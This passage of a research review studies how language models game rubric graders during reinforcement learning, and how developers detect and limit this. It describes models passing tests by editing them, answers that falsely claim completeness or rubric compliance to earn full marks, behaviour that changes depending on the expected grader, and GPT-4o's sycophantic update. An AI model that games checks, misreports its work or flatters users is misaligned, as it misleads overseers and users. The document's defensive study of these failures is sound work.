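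A model that is honest only when honesty seems to earn a reward can pass every safety test in which it expects a grader to check. It could then behave differently when it expects no check, or when it expects the grader to reward something else.

#### How well the method works

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model GPT-oss-120B, each to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party that each version favoured. On the three other tests, it also worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the method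 still failed to identify a known preference in three of the 12 cases.

A more independent check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for GPT-oss-120B rose from 33 points in the original to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the behaviour less strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model had apparently learned something broader than that specific behaviour.

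The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities, and Højmark and colleagues did not test a policy trained on rubrics. Rubric training might have a similar effect, since it also rewards a policy for producing what a grader scores highly. But prompt-specific criteria change with every question and the policy normally never sees them, which may make it harder to learn what the grader rewards than what a test suite rewards.

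## Reducing gaming during training

A better grader makes fewer errors, but filling gaps in the rubric requires new criteria. Developers often can't predict which criteria they will need because the policy's behavior changes during training. They can respond by changing the rubric, which criteria count at each step, what evidence the grader accepts, or the length of the training run.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

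*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks, during training, for differences between answers that the rubric misses. In its motivating example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

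At each step, the current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model (either the starting model or the previous version of the policy) writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to base every criterion on something in the answers and to separate helpful answers from "those gaming the system". After merging duplicates, the system adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric and computes the rewards.

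Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and measured how often its answers won on two benchmarks:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
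| Plus criteria from pairs, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing pairs of answers worked better than reading single answers, probably because a difference is easier to notice than an omission. But the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points after correcting for length, so much of it came with longer answers, which is a problem for a method meant to reduce gaming. In a separate run on expert science prompts, the new criteria raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 36.2% to 38.1%, a difference of about four questions.

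Rezaei and colleagues also argue mathematically that if true quality is a weighted sum over some complete set of criteria, the error in the training update has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers that limit. However, the argument assumes that every new criterion belongs in the complete set, and a mistaken one would introduce its own error.

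Some of the new criteria targeted gaming, including one against "over-specification and over-enumeration". The higher scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which don't use the rubric, suggest that training improved more than the model's ability to satisfy it. But the main experiments didn't count false credits, so they don't show directly whether gaming fell.

#### Evolving rubrics for research reports

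For research reports, the rubric's author may also lack facts that the policy finds while searching. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem while training an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations.

Before training, the system searches for material on most of the questions, and a language model uses the results to write an initial set of criteria that stays in place throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a question, along with the search results retrieved for them, and writes two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalise behaviour such as copying retrieved text word for word, which can raise a citation score without explaining anything.

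Grading would soon take too much computation if the system kept every new criterion. It therefore deletes criteria on which all the answers get the same score, and keeps a fixed number of the rest, choosing those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on one criterion and 1, 1, 1 and 0 on another, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.43, so the first criterion ranks higher.

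DR Tulu's average on four research and health benchmarks rose from 53.9 after imitation training to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The evolving criteria explain only a small part of this gain. Removing them lowered the average on three of the benchmarks by up to 2 points, although the difference grew as training went on.

A shorter test with fixed rubrics also gives evidence on whether research improves a rubric. After 500 steps, the policy trained with search-based rubrics averaged 56.7 and the one trained with rubrics written without a search averaged 55.6, compared with 54.7 before training. The advantage of search-based rubrics is small and comes from one run of each kind.

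The method doesn't need a strong grader. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the criteria and graded the answers, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using OpenAI's models.

Choosing criteria by standard deviation has two weaknesses. A criterion on which the grader guesses at random has a large standard deviation, so it can stay in the rubric. Also, if every answer shares a bad habit, the criterion against it has a standard deviation of zero and drops out of the rubric. GPT-4.1 would have to write it again once the answers began to differ.

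#### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, improve the rubric before training instead, but aim it at the better answers that the policy will write later. Their reasoning starts from the penalty on KL divergence. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

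where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting policy. With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1.0 gains about 148 times as much weight as one with a reward of 0.5. Low-scoring answers almost disappear, so errors in ranking them hardly matter.

If answer quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a 90% win rate against the starting policy for a reward that ranks every answer correctly. Reversing the ranking of the worse half of the answers lowers the win rate only to 89.8%, but reversing the ranking of the better half lowers it to 59.5%.

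To rank the better half of answers, a rubric has to distinguish between strong answers, which a weak policy rarely writes. Zhang and colleagues therefore collect answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric, and the system uses it to score all the answers and pick the top two. GPT-4.1 then adds or refines criteria based on the differences between those two, and the cycle repeats. For one patient with serious symptoms, two answers tied until the rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

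They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Rubric | Health, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
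| Refined on four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 29.6 |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so its preferences may inflate the win rates. The gains on HealthBench and PRBench, which use expert-written criteria, are better evidence.

The refined rubrics were still poor at separating good answers. On pairs of good answers, the initial rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice 40.3% of the time and the most refined ones 47.9%, with ties counted as wrong. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later. The rubrics stayed fixed during training, so they couldn't account for new habits the policies developed.

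### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can learn to game a criterion that stays the same throughout training. If opening with a bulleted summary satisfies "well organised" on every prompt, training reinforces the summary every time, whatever the rest of the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* makes such shortcuts less reliable by randomly leaving part of each rubric out of the reward.

At every step, the system picks which criteria to ignore for each prompt, always keeping at least three. It uses the same selection for all 16 answers, since otherwise GRPO would compare answers scored by different standards. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra compute for grading.

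The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored answers to prompts from outside the training set. This table compares the full rubric with hiding about half of it, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The gap is how many points higher GPT-4o-mini's score was than Claude's:

| Policy and subject | Claude's score, full rubric | Claude's score, half hidden | Gap, full rubric | Gap, half hidden |
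|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 43.9 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the largest science runs, Claude's score peaked near step 200 at 67.5 with the full rubric and 69.8 with half of it hidden. By step 600, it had fallen by 21.5 and 16.4 points, respectively. The full-rubric peak was about 10 points higher than the later average with hidden criteria. Hiding criteria therefore limits the damage when a developer stops training too late, but developers still need to stop in time.

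The medical gains are also uncertain. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the rubric hidden, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than the 23.2 with the full rubric.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure and the system hides each with a probability of one half, it hides all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, which raises the figure to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons. However, the largest gain came from a comparison that used the weaker of the two repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

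With 60% of the criteria hidden, the largest medical policy scored 27.7, slightly less than with the full rubric. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed produced an even lower score, 27.0. DR Tulu also favours such criteria, but it keeps replacing them, so this result may not apply to it.

Random selection is also as likely to leave out essential criteria as any others. In half of the steps, an answer about warfarin could omit the bleeding warning without losing reward. Always including essential criteria would be sensible, but the researchers didn't test this.

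### Making the grader ask for evidence

Some gaming succeeds because the grader gives credit to a response that claims the work is done without doing it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case while comparing two ways to prepare a policy for rubric training.

In the first, a larger teacher model read each rubric and wrote answers under instructions to maximise the score, and the policy learned to imitate them. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the next-token probabilities of the teacher, which could see the rubric. Both policies then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

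On science questions, the policy that had started with imitation increasingly stated that its answers were complete. When a prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that the steps had already been presented, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. The grader gave it full marks. The other policy supplied actual formulas but scored 0.648. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's.

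In 41.2% of the first policy's prompt groups, all eight answers earned full credit. The rubric reward could no longer distinguish empty answers from real ones, so it gave GRPO no signal for correcting the empty ones.

Wang and colleagues then had the same grader judge the flagged answers again under stricter instructions. The grader could not give credit for claims of correctness alone, and it had to quote the text that met each criterion about content. A further check removed the credit if the quotation was missing or contained only a heading or a request for an answer. The first policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.422 under the new instructions and to 0.404 after the check. The same grader could therefore recognise most of the empty answers when given more specific instructions.

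The second policy's average barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but it had few flagged answers to regrade. In a fairer test, GPT-4o-mini applied a similar rule to every answer on held-out prompts. Policies prepared by distillation scored higher in all seven comparisons, by 1.4 to 10.8 points. One possible reason is that the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance, which the first policy copied and reinforcement learning then amplified.

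Changing the teacher's instructions didn't solve the problem. In another run, the teacher was told to write a complete answer, with no instruction to maximise its score. The policy that imitated it later began to write outlines. Its answer about solid-state drives contained the instruction "provide a quantitative example" but no example, and still earned full marks. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

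Wang and colleagues used the stricter grading only to measure gaming, not as the training reward. Training on it would probably discourage empty claims, but a policy could learn to write sentences that are easy to quote and still false, because finding a quotation in the answer doesn't show that it is true.

#### Criteria against gaming

Developers can also add rubric criteria that penalise known tricks. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Early in the experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the grader. The researchers responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The first requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluation, much like Kimi K2's ban on answers that explain why they are good. The second requires a complete answer whose last sentence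 isn't cut off.

The size of the penalty depends on how the system combines the verdicts. He et al. gave a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so one line of self-praise could reduce the reward to 0. With an average over ten equally weighted criteria, the same line would lower the reward by only 0.1, and the policy could recover that loss if the praise caused another criterion to be wrongly marked as met.

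They also trained the grader on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. The policy's average on their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. They report that removing the two criteria brought back odd additions and overlong answers, but give no counts, so it is unclear how much each measure contributed.

Fixed criteria can catch only the tricks that developers already know about. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, general criteria helped less than new criteria drawn from the policy's answers. The general criteria are still worth including because they take almost no effort to add.

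### Stopping in time

None of these remedies removes gaming entirely, so a developer still has to decide when to stop training. The training score is a poor guide because it can keep rising after the policy's performance has peaked, as it did in the weak-grader runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better results on their benchmarks.

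A stronger judge that isn't used in training gives a better signal. It should come from a different model family, apply the same rubric, and grade answers to prompts that the policy hasn't trained on. The trend in the judge's scores and the training scores matters more than the size of the gap between them. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a judge that is always too strict lowers every score by a similar amount, so constant strictness can't make its scores fall while the training score rises. The judge could still mislead if its errors change with the policy's style.

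This needn't be expensive. Grading 300 answers every 25 steps over a 450-step run means grading 5,400 answers, which would cost about $720 at the price quoted earlier for Claude Opus 4.6. Measuring the self-internalization gap doesn't require a judge, but it can miss a rubric gap.

To find gaps in the rubric, the developer also needs to have judges compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's without using the rubric. This kind of comparison exposed the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader. The judges' instructions should describe what users want, and the judges should see each pair of responses in both orders.

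People should check both kinds of judge. None of these studies had people review answers during training to decide when to stop. The closest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose frontier judges reached a macro F1 of about 80 against human experts. That leaves plenty of room for error, especially on the unusual answers a policy writes late in training. A small sample can reveal common problems. If 10% of answers share a flaw, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

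Stopping when scores first level off can also be a mistake. Shao and colleagues saw scores on a research benchmark plateau for a while and then improve. It is safer to save every checkpoint, continue training for several more checks, and return to the best checkpoint if quality doesn't improve.

### What to monitor, in order

The cheapest checks come first. The later ones show whether the fault lies with the grader or the rubric.

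1. At every step, track the training score, the average length of answers, and the share of groups in which every answer gets full marks. Rapid growth in length or in perfect groups is a reason to look closer, but either fault can cause it.
2. Every 20 to 25 steps, search the highest-scoring answers for self-praise, mentions of the rubric, and instructions in place of content. If the grader credits criteria that these answers don't meet, the sign points to grader error. If every credit is correct but the additions make the answer worse, it points to a rubric gap.
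3. At the same checkpoints, have a stronger judge apply the same rubric. A training score that rises while the judge's score stalls or falls points to grader error.
4. Compare the policy with the starting model without showing the judges the rubric. If the stronger judge's rubric score is rising but the policy is losing this comparison, the likely cause is a rubric gap.
5. Have experts read about 30 random answers and a sample of the criteria on which the two graders disagree. A credit that the expert rejects confirms grader error, while a bad answer with correct verdicts on every criterion confirms a rubric gap. If the expert sides with the training grader, the stronger judge needs correcting.
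6. For grader error, use a stronger grader, require quotations, or split criteria that combine several demands. For a rubric gap, add criteria for the missing quality and test them on bad answers written to pass, as RubricArmor does. Then resume from a checkpoint saved before the decline.
7. If neither the stronger judge's score nor the comparison without a rubric improves over several checks, stop and keep the checkpoint that did best on both. Measure its final score on new prompts, because choosing the best of many checkpoints makes its earlier scores look too good.

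## Rewarding writing quality and personality

Expert readers often disagree about prose, which limits how reliably they can check a policy's answers and how much any reward for good writing can learn from them. If 80% of readers prefer one of two stories, two readers picked at random agree 68% of the time, and even a perfect reward matches a random reader's choice only 80% of the time.

### How far expert readers agree

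For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues hired professional copy-editors to look for "slop", a popular word for generic, low-quality AI writing. Three editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers. They largely agreed on which passages were bad, with 64% to 80% of one editor's marked passages overlapping another's. But they hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, but a measure that corrects for this reached only 0.21. GPT-5, given the same guide, agreed with the editors no better than chance. It labelled 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third.

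Agreement can be much higher. *RAVEL* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between pairs of experts who scored the same model-written texts. The texts may have varied more in quality, which would make them easier to score consistently. Agreement also depends on what readers are judging. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers who marked 30 Korean essays with a rubric agreed more on the total score than on creativity or natural phrasing. Readers' scores are therefore a firmer basis for rewarding general competence than for rewarding originality.

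Some systems remove disagreement between readers before training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a creative writing dataset in which three people compare each pair of texts. A language model then merges their comments into one checklist and resolves the conflicts.

Even when readers agree, they may not be able to put their reasons into criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with real decisions, such as prizes, paper acceptances and readers' votes. It compared models that predicted these decisions using only written criteria and programs with models that also learned directly from the texts. Criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

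Predictors that put more emphasis on the stated criteria captured less of the unstated preference. The unexplained part may not be taste, because a model trained on whole texts can pick up irrelevant clues, such as a popular topic, although Spangher and colleagues tried to remove these. Still, a rubric for fiction probably leaves out more of what readers value than a rubric for a legal answer does.

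### Judges that prefer model prose

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), a project led by Meta, tested whether language models recognise expert writing. Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 wrote a replacement of similar length for one section removed from a computer science paper. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals, in both orders. They preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When the judges instead used rubrics written for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

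Li and colleagues treat this as a failure of the judges, which assumes that the original sections were better. But no human compared the originals with the replacements, and a language model had chosen the papers for their writing quality. Some of the replacements may have been improvements.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) provides better evidence of the problem. On one set of pairs comparing human and AI writing, GPT-4o agreed with expert judges only 7.5% of the time. In another example, a language model preferred an AI-written paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and praised the AI version for its "emotional depth".

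People who follow a rubric can also favour model prose. All three readers of the Korean essays gave every language model a higher average score than the students. The students weren't expert writers, so the models' essays may have been better.

One possible explanation is that the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also teaches it to prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each training stage write stories and judge stories by the other family. They measured predictability as the average negative log-probability per token under another model, so a lower number means a more predictable story.

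Training made the writing more predictable. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the untrained model's, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. But training made no judge even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable story as the better one, though the data can't rule out a shift of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The study covers only two small model families and ten prompts, so large judges may behave differently. It also can't show whether judges favour their own family's style.

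After training, all five judges failed to reliably prefer a story to the same words in random order when asked which text was "more creative". One chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. When asked which text was "better", every judge reliably preferred the story. A rubric criterion that rewards "creativity" can therefore lead a small grader to favor nonsense, so developers should test the exact wording on such text.

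Rewarding unpredictable writing wouldn't be a safe remedy either. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories, partly by making the model choose its words more randomly. They rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which. Contradictions broke three of the eight less predictable stories. In one, a map showed a river, but the next line was a question about how the river could be missing from the map.

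A grader that doesn't share an expert's taste can still improve a weak writer. Motwani and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B could pick out the better of its own stories, as judged by GPT-5.2, and that the story it picked was better when it had more to choose from. This is why training the model on its own comparisons could work. When the same model was trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve.

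### Revising rubrics until expert writing scores higher

Li and colleagues traced the failure of their rubrics to the instructions given to the model that wrote them, which were to list the claims, methods and results that the missing section had to convey. The resulting checklists rewarded coverage, so a model could score well by covering the whole paper in the introduction. The original introductions lost points for leaving details to later sections.

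Their method, called RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics), revises those instructions:

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and follows the instructions to write a rubric with four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge scores the original section and a model's version from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program takes the weighted average and lowers it if the section is much longer or shorter than the original.
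3. Another model, the optimiser, receives the instructions, the average scores and a list of examples, starting with those where the expert did worst. It sees the judge's short reasons but not the sections themselves.
4. The optimiser rewrites the instructions to increase the expert's lead "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit makes it combine rules instead of endlessly adding them.
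5. The cycle repeats a set number of times, and the system keeps the best version.

The first test used 32 sections from eight papers to revise the instructions and 20 sections from five other papers to check them. On those 20 sections, the experts started 4.2 points behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, overtook it at the fourth revision, and led by 2.76 points at the fifth. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell by about 5 points while the experts' rose by less than 2.

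The best instructions gave 35% to 40% of the weight to keeping to the purpose of the section. Some of their rules are sensible, such as a ban on new claims in a conclusion. Others are doubtful, such as a ban on methods and exact results in an abstract, since many good abstracts include both. The optimiser succeeds by finding rules that distinguish expert writing from model writing, and these rules don't necessarily describe good writing.

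Li and colleagues tested whether the learned rubrics measure quality by using them to score papers of different quality. Well-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's writing, average ones 0.95 higher and weaker ones 0.37 higher, as expected if the rubrics measure quality. However, a language model also supplied the quality ratings, so the test isn't independent of model taste.

### What training on the new rubrics achieved

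Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on three tasks: writing a missing section of a paper, continuing a story, and writing a section of a Wikipedia article. The expert examples for developing the story rubrics came from novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, and the Wikipedia examples came from articles that the site's editors had rated highly. A much larger Qwen model graded the answers during training, and GPT-5.6 applied the learned rubrics in the final test. The scores are scaled so that the human text gets 10:

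| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model | Human verdicts for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 16 of 18 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 19 of 20 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | None |

The human verdicts are encouraging, but there are only 38, all from the researchers, who compared the trained and untrained models blind. The sections they judged were from their own papers, so they knew the subject well. They found that the untrained model filled its sections with unnecessary detail and its stories with clichéd similes. No reader compared the trained model with a stronger model or with the human originals, so only rubric scores support its lead over models such as Claude.

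Those scores favour the trained model because it had practised on the same kind of rubric. The paper task shows how much this matters. Li and colleagues developed one set of rubrics, trained on it, and developed a second set to target the flaws that remained. They trained again on both sets and kept a third for testing. The score in the first table is the lowest of the three:

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
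|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the model scored above the human originals on the first set of rubrics, but it did much worse on the second and no better on the third. It had mostly learned to satisfy one set of criteria. The second round brought a real gain on the third set, where the model tied with Claude 5.5 Opus.

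The second set of rubrics targeted the flaws of one partly trained model, and most of the other models scored above the human experts on it. Rubrics fitted to one model's flaws may therefore be poor measures of other models' writing.

Training also changed the prose in ways the rubrics did not capture. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human stories, 13 in the untrained model's stories and 27 in the trained model's. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by multiplying the rubric reward by a computed score for how closely features such as sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation matched the human text. The average fell to 20 words while the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the longer sentences had apparently not affected the judge's score.

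Li and colleagues attribute the small gain on Wikipedia sections to weak grading, which is plausible because the learned rubrics separated experts from Muse Spark by only 1.07 points on this task. Another plausible cause is that writing an encyclopedia section takes a lot of factual knowledge, which a model with 27 billion parameters may lack and a style reward can't supply.

### Learning from editors and voters

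Researchers can also train a reward model on expert edits, without written criteria. Chakrabarty and colleagues started with 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited. Each edit shows that the writer preferred the new version, and the writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. This method avoids a weakness of ordinary comparisons, which can force people to choose between two bad texts. The researchers trained a small reward model on the preferences and scores from 1,000 of these examples.

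In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, a much larger but less expert source. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories, after removing pairs with similar vote counts and correcting for length and time of posting. Their best models predicted the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge.

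Both groups tested their models on the same five collections of writing. The table shows how often each one chose the text that people had preferred. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI writing that wasn't designed to judge quality:

| Pairs being compared | Expert edits | Reddit votes | OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts | 99.8 | 50.2 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
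| Long stories | 80.6 | 47.2 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 47.8 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Acclaimed authors and student imitators | 67.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The expert-edit model has the best average, but much of its lead comes from the first row, where the task is only to recognise AI writing. The Pangram detector scores 100% on that row. Excluding that row, the expert-edit model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%. The expert-edit model's clearest advantage is on edited drafts, the kind of text it was trained on.

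Models that learned one group's taste also predicted another group's choices poorly. The Reddit model was close to chance on most of the expert-judged pairs, and the expert-edit model was close to chance on the public's choices.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested their reward model with nine professional writers. An editing model produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model picked the best. For each draft, three of the writers ranked the chosen revision, a random revision and the original. The chosen revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the original draft 2.26.

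Overall, the reward model and the experts preferred the same text 66% of the time. When the model's scores for two texts differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with its preference 55% of the time. When the scores differed by more than 3 points, agreement rose to 80%. Small score differences are therefore weak evidence of which text a writer would prefer, but GRPO can magnify them.

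Fein and colleagues found weaker agreement on new material. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories, then asked 46 online readers to compare the stories their reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt. The readers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. In both tests the reward model only selected among finished texts, so neither test measured what would happen if a policy trained against the reward model for hundreds of steps and learned to exploit its mistakes.

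### How a personality reward spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of a style reward going wrong in a deployed product. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, usually in metaphors. The increase became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses used the word about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

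The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training its use of creature words also rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Imitation may have strengthened the effect, since models learn partly by imitating answers from earlier models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5.

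The audit is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but it doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the scores, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, and doesn't measure how strongly it favoured them. OpenAI also doesn't report a training run without the reward, which would show how much of the increase the reward caused. The habit grew similarly with and without the Nerdy instructions, which fits OpenAI's explanation that it transferred from one setting to the other, but repeated imitation of earlier answers could have caused some of the growth in both.

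OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It used the creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in its coding agent, Codex. Developers who reward a style in one setting should therefore check for it in all other settings, and check the model's answers before using them to train the next model.

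### User feedback and the flattering GPT-4o

A more serious failure began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubts. Four days later, OpenAI began fully rolling back to the previous version.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included other changes, such as new ways of using memory and more recent data.

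OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful alone but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Adding a second reward can make training favour flattery even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the feedback reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback counts for a quarter as much as the main reward, the totals are 0.925 and 0.825, so the honest answer scores higher. If both count equally, the totals are 1.3 and 1.5, and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its reward signals.

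User feedback was therefore a likely contributor, but the published evidence doesn't establish it as the main cause. OpenAI doesn't describe a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. OpenAI also saw memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

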